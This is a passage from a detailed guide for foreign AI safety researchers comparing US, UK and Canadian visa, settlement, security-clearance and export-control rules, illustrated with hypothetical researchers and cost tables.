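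The State Department says it moved dates forward in earlier months partly because current policies had reduced the number of immigrant visas issued. It warns that the December dates (*Hindustan Times*, 2026) may move back if demand rises.

Meera should therefore file an NIW petition as soon as she has a credible case, even though she could not get the green card for many years. If USCIS approves it, she can normally keep its priority date for a later EB-1A petition. Suppose she files for an NIW in 2030 and for EB-1A in 2034, and USCIS approves both. She would enter the much shorter EB-1 queue with her 2030 date instead of a 2034 one.

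## Working in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has four main visas for a researcher who wants to stay longer than a fellowship: Global Talent, High Potential Individual, Graduate and Skilled Worker. They are worth checking in that order, because only the Skilled Worker visa ties the researcher to an employer. Visitor and exchange visas cover short stays only. Some government jobs, including at the UK AI Security Institute, also have nationality and vetting rules.

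### Global Talent

The Global Talent visa is for leaders and potential leaders in research, digital technology or the arts. According to *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology*, holders don't need a job offer or a minimum salary. They can take a job, work for themselves or run a company, and they can change or stop work without telling the Home Office. A researcher living on a grant can therefore work in London without an employer.

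Winners of a few major prizes can apply directly for the Global Talent visa, but everyone else first needs an endorsement from a body that covers their field. Doyle Clayton's *Global Talent visa* lists the Royal Society for natural and medical science, the Royal Academy of Engineering, the British Academy for humanities and social science, UKRI (the national research funder) and Tech Nation for digital technology. An AI governance researcher would normally apply to the British Academy, while an engineer at a company would apply to Tech Nation, which covers artificial intelligence.

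Researchers can get an endorsement in four ways, according to the University of Bristol's *Global Talent visa*. Three are fast because someone else has already assessed the applicant. These are for people with a qualifying post at an approved institution, an individual fellowship on an approved list, or a role on a grant from a funder that UKRI recognizes. The endorsing body usually replies within 14 working days, according to the Royal Society's *What does the Global Talent visa offer?* The approved fellowships are mainly competitive academic awards, so MATS may not count. A philanthropic grant helps only if UKRI has approved both the funder and the host.

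Other researchers go through full peer review. Early-career applicants normally need a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a CV, and a letter from an established expert who can explain their promise. Tech Nation has usually asked for three letters and up to ten documents. These must show that people in the field see the applicant as a potential leader and that the applicant meets two of four further criteria, which include technical contributions and published research. Linh could reuse much of her O-1A file, and as a potential leader she would not have to prove she had already reached the top of her field.

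Tech Nation takes five to eight weeks to decide on an endorsement, and the Home Office then usually takes three weeks to decide on the visa if the applicant is abroad, or eight if they are already in the UK. Applying for an endorsement does not extend an applicant's permission to stay, so a visa with two months left could expire before Tech Nation replies.

### High Potential Individual and Graduate

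The High Potential Individual visa is for people who earned a degree from a leading university outside the United Kingdom in the past five years. The Home Office publishes a list of universities for each graduation year, based on international rankings. The visa lasts two years, or three for someone with a doctorate, and holders cannot extend it or get it a second time. They do not need a job offer and may be self-employed.

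The government expanded the list in November 2025 to roughly the world's top 100 universities and capped the route at 8,000 applications a year. It now plans to include the top 150 and raise the cap in proportion, according to Lee & Thompson's *UK Budget 2026* (2026). Linh would get three years if her American university is on the list for 2027. Meera is less likely to qualify, since the first list, in 2022, included no Indian universities.

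The Graduate visa is for people who have just finished a British degree and are still in the country on a Student visa. It costs £937, according to UKCISA (2026), an advice body for international students. Applicants with a bachelor's or master's degree get two years if they apply by 31 December 2026 and 18 months if they apply later. Those with a doctorate get three years whenever they apply. Travers Smith's *UK Budget 2026* (2026) reports that graduates of some universities with good visa compliance and job outcomes will still get two years after that date, but the government has not named the universities. A master's student whose university has already confirmed her result would benefit from applying before the new year.

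A small nonprofit can hire someone on either visa without a sponsor licence, and then has at least 18 months to get one before it has to sponsor them.

### Skilled Worker

For a Skilled Worker visa, a licensed employer picks the official occupation code that matches the job and issues an electronic certificate of sponsorship. Most new jobs must be at degree level.

The salary must reach both a general threshold of £41,700 and the going rate for the occupation, currently the occupation's national median. *Salaries Requirements Review Report Jan 2026* (2026), by the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government, says the going rate stops employers from underpaying foreign staff for their type of work, while the general threshold limits the migration of people who would pay little tax.

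*Skilled Worker visa*, the official guide, lists a lower minimum salary of £33,400 for new entrants (people who are under 26, recent graduates or in professional training), postdocs, and people with a relevant doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The minimum is £37,500 for people with a relevant doctorate in another subject. The salary must also be at least 70% of the going rate for new entrants and postdocs, 80% for people with a STEM doctorate and 90% for people with another doctorate. Recent graduates count as new entrants only if they studied in Britain, so Meera could be a new entrant only if she were under 26. New entrants can use the lower salary requirement for at most four years, including any time on a Graduate visa.

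A research engineer would probably fall under the occupation code for software developers. Hunt UK Visa Sponsors, a commercial site that republishes the official rates, lists its going rate as £54,700. The table applies this rate to three salaries. The lowest is invented, the middle one is GovAI's £12,000 for three months, annualised, and the highest is the bottom of the salary range 80,000 Hours offered for a recruiter in London.

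| Salary | Standard (£54,700) | STEM doctorate (£43,760) | New entrant (£38,290) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | No | No | Yes |
| £48,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| £84,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No survey of British AI safety salaries exists, but these examples suggest that experienced staff at a well-funded nonprofit qualify easily, while junior staff often need a discounted salary threshold. Policy and research jobs under other occupation codes have different going rates. The employer must choose the code that matches the job's duties, even if another code has a lower rate.

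The law firm Reiss Edwards says that only guaranteed basic pay counts toward the Skilled Worker salary requirement, so a bonus or free housing cannot make up a shortfall. According to Irwin Mitchell's *New payment requirements for Skilled Workers*, employers must also meet the going rate in each pay period, though some averaging is allowed. A nonprofit waiting for a grant therefore cannot pay a researcher half her salary in March and the rest in the summer.

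### Getting a sponsor licence

A small organization applies online for a sponsor licence and pays £611, the rate for charities and small companies, according to Mondaq's *UK visa and immigration fee changes from 8 April 2026*. It must show that it is genuine and operates lawfully in the United Kingdom, usually with at least four documents, such as bank statements, a lease, proof of employer's liability insurance and tax registration. It must also have a real job to fill.

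The organization names a senior person in Britain who is responsible for the licence, and someone to run the online sponsorship system. At least one person with access to that system must normally be an employee who is British or settled. A small new nonprofit may struggle to meet this requirement if all its staff are on visas.

The Home Office usually decides on a sponsor licence application within eight weeks and may inspect the organization's office first. For another £750 it aims to decide in about ten working days, but it accepts only a limited number of these faster applications. A licensed organization has to keep copies of contracts and contact details, and report within ten working days if the researcher doesn't start, leaves, or has her salary cut. If the Home Office revokes the licence, everyone the organization sponsors usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the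 country.

A director could do all this in a few days of work spread over two months. A research group inside a larger charity may not need to, because the charity is the legal employer and can use its own licence.

### Five years of fees for a couple

Suppose a researcher whose employer is a charity applies from abroad with her partner for five-year visas. The application fee figures come from *Apply for the Global Talent visa* and NHS Employers' *Increases to visa fees announced* (2026). Each person also pays a health surcharge of £1,035 a year for access to the National Health Service. The employer pays the immigration skills charge, a levy on sponsors that has been £480 a year for charities and small companies since December 2025.

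| | Skilled Worker | Global Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Application fees for two | £3,236 | £1,532 |
| Health surcharge for two | £10,350 | £10,350 |
| Certificate of sponsorship | £525 | £0 |
| Skills charge | £2,400 | £0 |
| Total | £16,511 | £11,882 |

A larger company pays a skills charge of £1,320 a year, which raises the Skilled Worker total to £20,711. Some scientific research occupation codes are exempt from the charge, but the software developer code is not. The employer must pay the skills charge and the certificate fee itself, and the couple owe the other £13,586 unless the employer helps. The Home Office updated its *UK visa fees* on 10 September 2026, so applicants should check the amounts again before they budget.

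The couple have to pay the whole health surcharge in advance, but a Global Talent applicant can reduce the first bill by choosing a shorter visa. One-year visas would cost the couple £3,602, although they would have to pay the application fees again to extend them.

### The plan to make settlement slower

Skilled Workers can currently apply for settlement (permanent residence) after five years if they earn at least £41,700 and at least the going rate for their job. Global Talent holders can apply after three years, or five if Tech Nation endorsed them as potential leaders. Time abroad for research does not count against Global Talent holders, so they could spend several months with collaborators in Berkeley without delaying their applications.

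On 2 November 2026, the government announced a plan to make ten years the normal wait for settlement. The Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (2026) argues that people now settle almost automatically after a fixed period and that the wait should depend on what they contribute. Lewis Silkin's *Home Office Sets Out Revised Earned Settlement Framework* (2026) describes the proposed waits.

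| Proposed wait | Who would qualify |
|---|---|
| 3 years | People who earned £125,141 in three of the past four years, and a "highest talent group" |
| 5 years | People who earned £50,271 in three of the past five years, and some public sector staff |
| 10 years | Most others who earned £12,571 in five of the past seven years |
| 20 years | People who broke immigration rules as adults or recently claimed benefits |

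None of these waiting periods is in force. Right to Remain, in *Making sense of the government’s earned settlement plans* (2026), expects the first rules in December 2026, taking effect in January 2027, with more to follow over two years. Richmond Chambers, in *Earned Settlement* (2026), considers the timing uncertain. The plan would also affect people already in the country, and VWV warns in *Earned Settlement* (2026) that they will get no blanket protection.

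A researcher on £48,000 would earn £2,271 a year too little to qualify for the five-year wait. The longer wait would mean a second five-year visa, which would cost the couple and their employer another £17,005 at today's rates. The employer should consider a small raise for three years if it can afford one. The raise should leave some margin above the threshold, because the government has not said whether it will count gross or taxable earnings, and the thresholds will move with income tax bands.

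Salmon (2026) points out in *How earned settlement will affect UK research* that many postdocs and technicians earn less than £50,271. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, raised the same problem in Parliament. Their objection is strong for AI safety, where a researcher may have taken a lower salary to do work she considers more important. The government replied to a parliamentary committee that most people would still be able to stay, and that the question was when they would get permanent rights. That is true, but a Skilled Worker would spend five more years dependent on a sponsor.

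Global Talent holders will probably be in the three-year group, but this is not guaranteed. Macfarlanes' *Earned Settlement* (2026) places them there. Salmon also thinks this is likely, but notes that the government has not defined the "highest talent group". The government was waiting for a report from the Migration Advisory Committee, which came out on 17 November and did not expressly say who should belong to that group.

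The minimum earnings requirement for settlement also matters for independent researchers. Lewis Silkin's *Migration Advisory Committee Makes Recommendations On The Future Of The Global Talent* (2026) reports the committee's estimate that between 8% and 21% of main applicants granted Global Talent visas in 2022/23 earned less than £12,571 in their second year. The committee recommends raising the minimum for settlement to the equivalent of full-time work at the National Living Wage. A tax-free research stipend may not count as earnings, so researchers who plan to rely on one for several years may want to check first.

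Couples would do better to move together, because a partner who arrives with the researcher could settle at the same time, while one who joined later would have to complete the full wait. Years on a Student or Graduate visa would no longer count towards settlement for anyone, according to Farrer & Co's *Earned Settlement* (2026). A new graduate who already qualifies for Global Talent should therefore consider applying for it straight away instead of taking a Graduate visa first.

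### Other changes since 2025

The government has raised some barriers and lowered others. The table gives the status of each change in early December 2026.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| General salary threshold rose from £38,700 to £41,700 | In force since 22 July 2025 |
| Shorter Graduate visa | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Upper-intermediate (B2) English for settlement | Enacted, starts 26 March 2027 |
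| Lower going rates, set at the 25th percentile of pay | Proposed for spring 2027 |
| General salary threshold raised in line with 2026 wages | Proposed for spring 2027 |
| End of the salary discount for doctorates | Proposed for spring 2027 |
| Single salary floor of £33,400 for new entrants | Proposed for spring 2027 |
| More research companies able to host Global Talent researchers on approved grants | Proposed for spring 2027 |
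| Up to six months for the "highest skilled" to find a new sponsor, instead of 60 days | Proposed for 2027 |
| Refund of Global Talent visa fees in AI, deep tech and quantum | Announced, not yet in place |

The salary changes could help a software engineer, because a going rate at the 25th percentile would be well below £54,700. They would hurt someone with a doctorate whose job pays between £33,400 and £41,700, unless that person also counts as a new entrant. Vanessa Ganguin Immigration Law's *Autumn Budget 2026 UK Immigration Measures Affecting Employers* (2026) reports that the Migration Advisory Committee saw no reason for the discount because it found no evidence that people with doctorates earn less than the average worker. But an average across all industries is weak evidence about pay at a new nonprofit, which might offer its first researcher £38,000.

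The fee refund would help most if it covered the health surcharge, which makes up 87% of the couple's Global Talent bill. The committee acknowledged that this upfront cost worries applicants with families but did not find enough evidence to recommend wider fee cuts.

### The same job offer in London and San Francisco

In mid-December 2026, Meera gets three offers for similar work. One is from a London nonprofit that has a sponsor licence and would pay £84,000. The others are from a company and a research nonprofit in San Francisco. Her husband would move with her.

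| | London nonprofit | San Francisco company | San Francisco research nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Skilled Worker | H-1B | H-1B, outside the annual limit |
| Likely start | February 2027 | October 2027 at the earliest | March or April 2027 |
| Lottery | None | 22% to 31% chance at wage Level I, 63% to 78% at Level IV | None |
| Ordinary government charges | About $21,600 for the couple for five years | $2,000 to $5,000 per petition | $2,000 to $5,000 per petition |
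| Possible extra charges | None proposed | $203,265 | $100,000 |
| May her husband work at once? | Yes | No | No |

The London date allows a week or two for the certificate and documents and three weeks for the Home Office. If the job needs ATAS clearance, Meera might not start until March. A London employer without a licence would need about two more months. The date for the San Francisco nonprofit assumes it pays USCIS for a fast decision and Meera then waits six to eleven weeks for an interview in India. The lottery odds are those estimated earlier for March 2026.

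London's ordinary charges are much higher, but they include health care, while an American employer would usually spend thousands of dollars a year on a researcher's insurance. The possible US charges matter more. Neither the $100,000 charge nor the $103,265 fee is in force, but a small employer may not want to make an offer while either could still apply.

The British decision is also more predictable because it depends on whether Meera's job, salary and documents meet the rules, not on a lottery. The route through the US research nonprofit is nearly as predictable, apart from the consular checks.

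The difference is largest if she wants to settle permanently. British settlement does not depend on where she was born, and on £84,000 she could apply after five years under either the current rules or the planned ones. In the United States, the EB-2 queue for people born in India was more than 13 years behind in December. The British rules may change again before she qualifies, but even the ten-year wait would be shorter.

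With the salaries and rents used earlier, she would have about $13,000 a year more left in San Francisco than in London. Her husband would cover that gap by earning about £10,000 a year after tax in London. We would choose London in her position, and the choice would be easy if he wanted to keep working.

Lukas, who is single and German, has less reason to choose the UK. His wait for an EB-2 green card is under two years, and the American limits on partners' work do not affect him. If the San Francisco nonprofit offered him the same job, he could reasonably take it for the higher pay. The US entry ban leaves Tunde only the H-1B and O-1, but his Nigerian passport does not stop him from applying for a UK Skilled Worker or Global Talent visa.

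## Roles limited by citizenship, clearance or export control

Some AI safety jobs are closed even to researchers who have a visa and permission to work. A government may hire only its own citizens, a job may require a security clearance, or the work may involve technology that US law restricts for people of certain nationalities. A researcher who is exempt from one limit may still face another. For example, US export controls do not restrict what a Chinese citizen with a green card can see at work, but most federal agencies still cannot hire her.

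### Government jobs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models for the US government, requires citizenship for its staff jobs. NIST (2025) advertised a research scientist post in Washington or San Francisco, paying $120,579 to $195,200, with the line "US Citizenship required". A later NIST vacancy at CAISI lists "U.S. citizenship" and "Suitable for Federal employment" among its conditions. CAISI has little room to make exceptions because a 1976 executive order closes most permanent federal jobs to non-citizens.

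Foreign researchers may still be able to work with CAISI without joining its staff. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements, and applicants should ask which nationalities are eligible.

Eligibility for US policy fellowships often depends on where the fellow will work. Federal agencies normally require citizenship, congressional offices can also employ some permanent residents who are seeking citizenship, and think tanks usually require only work authorization. The American Association for the Advancement of Science requires US citizenship for its policy fellowships but accepts dual nationals.

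The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much more open. For technical roles, it says "we can hire almost all nationalities and sponsor visas". Non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, permanent residence or EU settled status. As citizens of India and Nigeria, Meera and Tunde could therefore meet the rules for a policy job, but they would still need a visa that allowed the work, and AISI mentions sponsorship only for technical roles. Lukas, newly arrived from Germany, probably could not meet the nationality rules.

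Lukas has the advantage in Brussels because EU staff rules require contract staff to be citizens of a member state unless the Commission grants an exception. The European Commission (2026) expects to hire about 40 contract staff in 2027, if the budget allows, to enforce the EU's AI Act. *The AI Office is hiring*, an earlier recruitment notice on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes work such as analysing the risks of general-purpose models and investigating their developers.

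### Security clearance

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. Researchers cannot apply for one themselves. They need an employer or agency to sponsor them for a job that requires it.

Only US citizens can hold a full US clearance. Non-citizens with rare skills can occasionally get limited access for a specific project, but not to Top Secret material. The application asks applicants to list their close foreign contacts and up to ten years of addresses and jobs. There is no fixed residence requirement, though investigators may need longer to check years spent abroad. Dual nationality does not disqualify anyone by itself, but officials consider whether family, money or loyalties abroad could expose the applicant to pressure. In 2025, Top Secret vetting took around eight months for most applicants.

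Permanent residents usually have to wait five years before they can apply for US citizenship. If Meera's green card took 13 years, she would be at least 18 years away from a staff job at CAISI.

British vetting depends more on residence. The two lower levels that the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses, the Counter Terrorist Check and Security Check (SC), usually require at least two years of recent UK residence. Developed Vetting (DV), the highest of the three, usually requires ten years or more according to AISI's general guidance, but the requirement listed in one AISI vacancy is around five, so applicants should ask which applies to the job. DV can take several months, so a researcher on a short visa also needs to know whether she can start work before it finishes.

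Some British employers also consider past nationality. The Alan Turing Institute in London warns applicants for defence work that former nationalities, foreign connections and place of birth can restrict eligibility, so a researcher who has given up Chinese citizenship could still be ineligible. Another security research job at the institute required eligibility for Developed Vetting (DV), a high level of UK security clearance (The Alan Turing Institute, 2026).

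Most safety jobs do not need a clearance, and AISI does not require vetting for every role. Clearance matters most when a test's questions or results are classified. For example, a tester checking whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon has to know the right answer, which may be secret. In 2024, the US nuclear security agency tested an Anthropic model in a classified setting. Company staff without clearance could help build such a test but could not see all its results.

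Companies sometimes recruit people who already have a security clearance. The Western Journal's *Anthropic's Job Openings Reveal the AI Threats Coming Next* describes a job managing Anthropic's work on weapons threats, for which an active Top Secret clearance is desirable.

### When sharing technology counts as an export

If a US company lets a foreign employee in San Francisco read controlled source code, US law treats this as an export to her country, known as a deemed export. Explaining controlled technology to her in a meeting can also count as a deemed export.

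1. **Is the information public?** The rules exclude published papers and most open-source code. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning scientific research that the researchers are free to publish. A university alignment project usually qualifies, but a company's secret training method does not.
2. **Does a control cover it?** The Commerce Department publishes a list of controlled technology and the countries for which each item needs a licence.
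3. **Is the employee a "foreign person"?** US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not.
4. **Which nationality counts?** Commerce uses her most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The State Department runs separate rules for military technology, known as ITAR, and counts every citizenship she has held.
5. **Does her country need a licence?** If it does and no exception applies, the employer must get the licence before giving her access.

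According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, each licence application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials use to judge the risk that that person will pass the technology on. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

Employers should settle these questions before filing for a visa, because they must state on the H-1B and O-1A petition forms whether the job requires an export licence.

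### Weights, chips and security work in December 2026

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department created an export control on unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ computer operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The Trump administration did not enforce it and formally rescinded the underlying rule in November 2026. The replacement took effect on 19 November, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). No standing control now covers weights as such, so a Chinese employee can normally work with them without a licence.

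National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new rule keeps controls on advanced chips and the technology behind them. The main restrictions on AI chips, introduced in 2022 and 2023, exempted deemed exports, but older controls on processor design can still require a licence for a Chinese employee. Using a chip to train a model does not reveal how to make the chip, and few safety researchers need to see confidential chip designs.

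Most defensive security work needs no licence either. Controls do cover some technology for encryption and for building tools that break into computers. Exceptions usually allow US companies to share it with Chinese employees but not Iranian ones.

Testing a model can also produce controlled information. If a tester gets an unreleased model to give detailed weapons advice, the output may be technology the tester is not allowed to receive. Just Security recommends that laboratories log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

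Commerce can also impose a new control by writing to a single company. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter cited a risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

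The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted them from the controls on Mythos 5 but not those on Fable 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The legal basis for this order was uncertain. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. But Just Security warns that the government could issue a similar order to any laboratory. A foreign researcher who needs no licence today could therefore suddenly lose access to her own project.

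### A Chinese engineer on a security team

Wei, a hypothetical Chinese citizen, has finished a US doctorate and is working under OPT. In December 2026, a San Francisco AI company offers him a job on its security team. The table compares him with Shirin, an Iranian citizen with the same record who is also in the United States. If she were in Iran, the entry ban would stop her before the company had to consider export controls.

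| Task | Wei (China) | Shirin (Iran) |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the network for intruders | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Protecting unpublished weights | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Building controlled break-in tools | Exception usually applies | Licence needed |
| Reading controlled chip designs | Depends on the design | Licence needed |
| Tests that could produce military technical data | Policy of refusing licences | Policy of refusing licences |

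The company can hire Wei and let him start most of this work immediately, but it should keep him out of the last kind of test and check any chip designs before sharing them. Shirin could do the first two tasks, but she could not start a job that mainly involves building break-in tools until the government granted a licence, which it might refuse. Her employer would also have to check the separate US sanctions on Iran.

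A green card would remove the deemed-export limits for either of them. If Wei became a Canadian citizen instead, the Commerce Department would treat him as Canadian, but the State Department would still count his Chinese citizenship.

### When an employer can demand citizenship

Employers sometimes respond to export rules by advertising for "US citizens only", which is usually illegal. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, employers with at least four staff generally may not reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum or most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. An exception applies if a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship, as with CAISI jobs.

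Export control rarely justifies limiting a job to US citizens, because permanent residents and refugees can see controlled technology without a licence. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it discriminated against non-citizens in its export checks.

Wei has less protection because this part of the law does not cover people on temporary visas. An employer can also refuse to sponsor him. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which does cover people on temporary visas, bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race or national origin. Title VII does not ban discrimination by citizenship alone, so if an employer barred Chinese citizens, the dispute would be over whether it was really excluding people of Chinese origin. Section 1981, an older civil rights law, may also help him, since federal courts in California have applied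 it to discrimination against non-citizens.

If a recruiter tells a researcher that export rules exclude them, the researcher should ask in writing which task needs a licence and whether the company would apply for one. They should also get legal advice quickly, because some complaints must be filed within 180 days.

### Nationality limits at laboratories

No leading AI company appears to have announced a ban on hiring any nationality. In late November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer, said on a podcast that Anthropic does not like hiring Chinese people. VietTimes' *Cựu kỹ sư OpenAI cáo buộc Anthropic* reports that Anthropic did not immediately comment and that several graduates of a university in Wuhan had joined the company that year. Those hires are evidence against a complete ban, but they do not show whether Chinese applicants are held to a higher standard.

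PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* reports that Google and OpenAI tightened checks on staff and job applicants in 2024 because of fears about Chinese spying. Anthropic has reportedly moved its most sensitive models to computers with stricter access controls. Its 2025 restrictions on Chinese-owned companies apply to customers, not employees.

The Information reported that US officials discussed barring foreign staff at US laboratories from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a June 2026 executive order after companies objected, according to Just Security. In January, eleven senators asked the Energy Department to ban Chinese citizens from its national laboratories. About 3,200 Chinese citizens had received permission to work there in fiscal year 2024, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*.

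The senators argue that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services and that vetting cannot protect people from intimidation. This is the best argument for a ban, since an honest researcher with a clean record could still come under pressure through her parents in China. Stronger computer security would not solve that problem. RAND points out that a company can lock weights on a server, but people also remember ideas about how to train models and can leak them in conversation.

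Espionage is a real threat. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Chinese citizen working at Google with stealing AI trade secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, argues that the leading AI labs are vulnerable to Chinese espionage. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks makes a similar case but relies on that report, so it is not independent evidence.

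But a nationality rule is a poor way to find spies. It would exclude Wei even if he had no contact with the Chinese government. It would miss an American who sold secrets for money, and a naturalized citizen whose parents live in Shanghai, even though she could face the same pressure as Wei. Extending the rule to her would mean treating US citizens as suspects because of their family origin, and critics already worry that the checks encourage hostility towards staff of Asian descent.

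Laboratories would also lose many of their best people under a ban. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure covers every nationality, so a ban on Chinese citizens alone would affect fewer people. Some of those excluded might take their knowledge to a rival country. The Federation of American Scientists makes this argument about researchers whom the government refuses grants on security grounds, but it is warning about incentives and does not count how many have left.

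Even a company's statements can drive researchers away. Yao Shunyu, who worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cited Anthropic's statements about China as one reason he left for Google DeepMind. The field kept his skills because he moved to another Western laboratory, but a government ban covering every US laboratory would have left him fewer places to go.

We think laboratories should screen people according to what they can access, as Just Security proposes. Most staff would need only basic checks. People who run cyber or weapons tests would answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy raw weights or turn off a model's safeguards would face much closer scrutiny, regardless of citizenship.

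California law complicates this because job applicants can ask for a copy of certain background reports by outside investigators. One witness told the Senate that companies cannot run proper counterintelligence checks if they must show the results to the candidate. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 offers federal help with vetting, which could let officials keep the evidence secret and give the company only a recommendation. Wei could then lose a job over a mistake he had no chance to correct, so any such system should at least let him appeal to someone who can see the evidence.

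## Moving to Canada, Switzerland or the European Union

Canada, Switzerland and the European Union have AI safety employers, although far fewer than the Bay Area or London. They are realistic alternatives for a researcher who is not selected in the H-1B lottery, holds a passport from a country on the US entry ban list, or has a British job offer that pays too little for a Skilled Worker visa.

Sana, a hypothetical 29-year-old Pakistani citizen, has just finished a computer science doctorate in Lahore. She is single, speaks excellent English and has never had a full-time job. A San Francisco company wanted to hire her but lost the H-1B lottery, so she is looking elsewhere.

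### A Canadian work permit

A Canadian employer hiring from abroad often first needs a Labour Market Impact Assessment, in which the employment department judges how the hire would affect workers in Canada. The Global Talent Stream shortens this step to ten business days, according to MLT Aikins' *Employer options for streamlined immigration paths for AI professionals* (2026). Of the stream's two categories, Category A is for innovative companies hiring someone with unusual skills, and requires a referral from a designated partner organization. Category B is open to companies of any size if the job is on a list that includes software engineers, data scientists and cybersecurity specialists.

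Most safety employers would use Category B. The employer pays C$1,000 for the assessment and commits to a plan to benefit Canadian workers, for example by training them. Sana then applies for a work permit, which the immigration department aims to process in about two weeks. She pays C$155 for the permit and C$85 for fingerprints and a photograph, according to Moving2Canada in March 2026. The permit lets her work only for that employer.

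On 4 June 2026 the government announced a faster route for AI professionals within the same stream. MLT Aikins noted that month that the government had not said which occupations would qualify. They are hard to guess from Canada's official list of occupations, because only two of its codes, for data scientists and for software developers, include job titles that mention AI, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s NOC System Wasn’t Built For Immigration*. An engineer who studies the inner workings of models could probably use one of these codes, but there is no obvious code for an AI governance researcher.

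Universities have easier options. They can usually hire a postdoctoral researcher without a labour market assessment, and a visiting researcher can work at a public university for up to 120 days a year without a work permit. Sana would still need a visa to enter.

Researchers should treat Canada's official processing times as a best case. Immigration experts warn that security screening could delay researchers whom universities have already recruited (Campbell, *Canada Invests in Top Global Researchers But Visa Delays Persist*, 2026). Canada's immigration department has promised to process applications from doctoral students and their families in 14 days. When a member of Parliament asked how security checks could fit into that time, an official said that every application gets them but could not explain how they would be done in 14 days (House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship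 and Immigration, *Evidence*, 2026).

### Permanent residence in Canada

Most skilled workers outside Quebec apply for permanent residence through Express Entry, which ranks candidates by points and invites the highest scorers. Sana cannot enter the ranking yet because she has no skilled work experience. After a year in Toronto, at age 30, she would score 481 on the points table in use in 2025.

| Factor | Points |
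|---|---|
| Age 30 | 105 |
| Doctorate | 150 |
| Excellent English | 136 |
| One year of Canadian work | 40 |
| Bonus for combining education with English or Canadian work | 50 |
| Total | 481 |

That is probably not enough, because the 2025 rounds for people with Canadian experience required more than 510 points. Since March 2025, a job offer no longer adds points. Learning French would help most. An upper-intermediate level would add 62 points and let her enter separate rounds for French speakers, where the cut-off fell as low as 379 in 2025. A provincial nomination adds 600 points and almost guarantees an invitation.

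Canada also holds rounds for particular occupations. In February 2026 it added a category for researchers with Canadian work experience, but CIC News' *Canada unveils four-pronged approach to re-defining top picks for permanent residence through* (2026) lists only two eligible occupations: university lecturers and professors, and post-secondary teaching and research assistants. A year at a safety nonprofit would not normally count. Singh reports in *Canada Express Entry 2026 opens PR for aviation, military, senior managers* that science and technology workers also remain eligible, but Sana should check the list because the 2025 version of that category dropped software developers and data scientists.

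Researchers may face more competition for permanent residence in Canada. The government's immigration plan for 2027 to 2029 cuts the places for federal high-skilled workers in 2027 from 111,000 to 100,000 and raises those for provincial nominees from 92,500 to 95,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Canada announces immigration plan for 2027–2029, adds 2 lakh permanent residence spaces* (2026). The plan also adds up to 100,000 places in 2027 for workers already in Canada and their families. MLT Aikins' *Federal Government Announces Its 2027–2029 Immigration Levels Plan* (2026) says the government will choose these workers with the provinces to meet regional labour needs, which may not include AI research in Toronto.

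Immigration rules are different in Montreal because Quebec selects its own economic immigrants, and it requires good French from most skilled workers. Someone could therefore work in English at a Montreal laboratory for three years and still be unable to settle there permanently.

### Offers to H-1B holders and foreign researchers

In July 2023, Canada offered H-1B holders in the United States a work permit that lasted up to three years, allowed them to work for any employer and required no job offer. The program reached its limit of 10,000 applications within 48 hours. But only 1,625 people had arrived on the permit by December 2024, according to *Canada makes another run at luring top tech talent from the U.S.* (Osman, 2025).

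The government promised another accelerated route for H-1B holders in its November 2025 budget. The immigration department said in a December briefing that it would launch the route "in the coming months" (IRCC, *CIMM*, 2025). On 8 June 2026, an official told the parliamentary committee that the department was still studying options and had made no decision. She added that most H-1B holders already work in occupations that qualify for the Global Talent Stream. That stream is less attractive than the 2023 permit because it requires a Canadian job and restricts the holder to one employer.

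The same official said that in 2025 Canada admitted more than 9,700 permanent residents who intended to work in AI-related occupations, and issued about 5,000 work permits for people in those occupations. The occupations include software development, so the totals probably include many ordinary programmers. Some of the new permanent residents may also have been living in Canada already.

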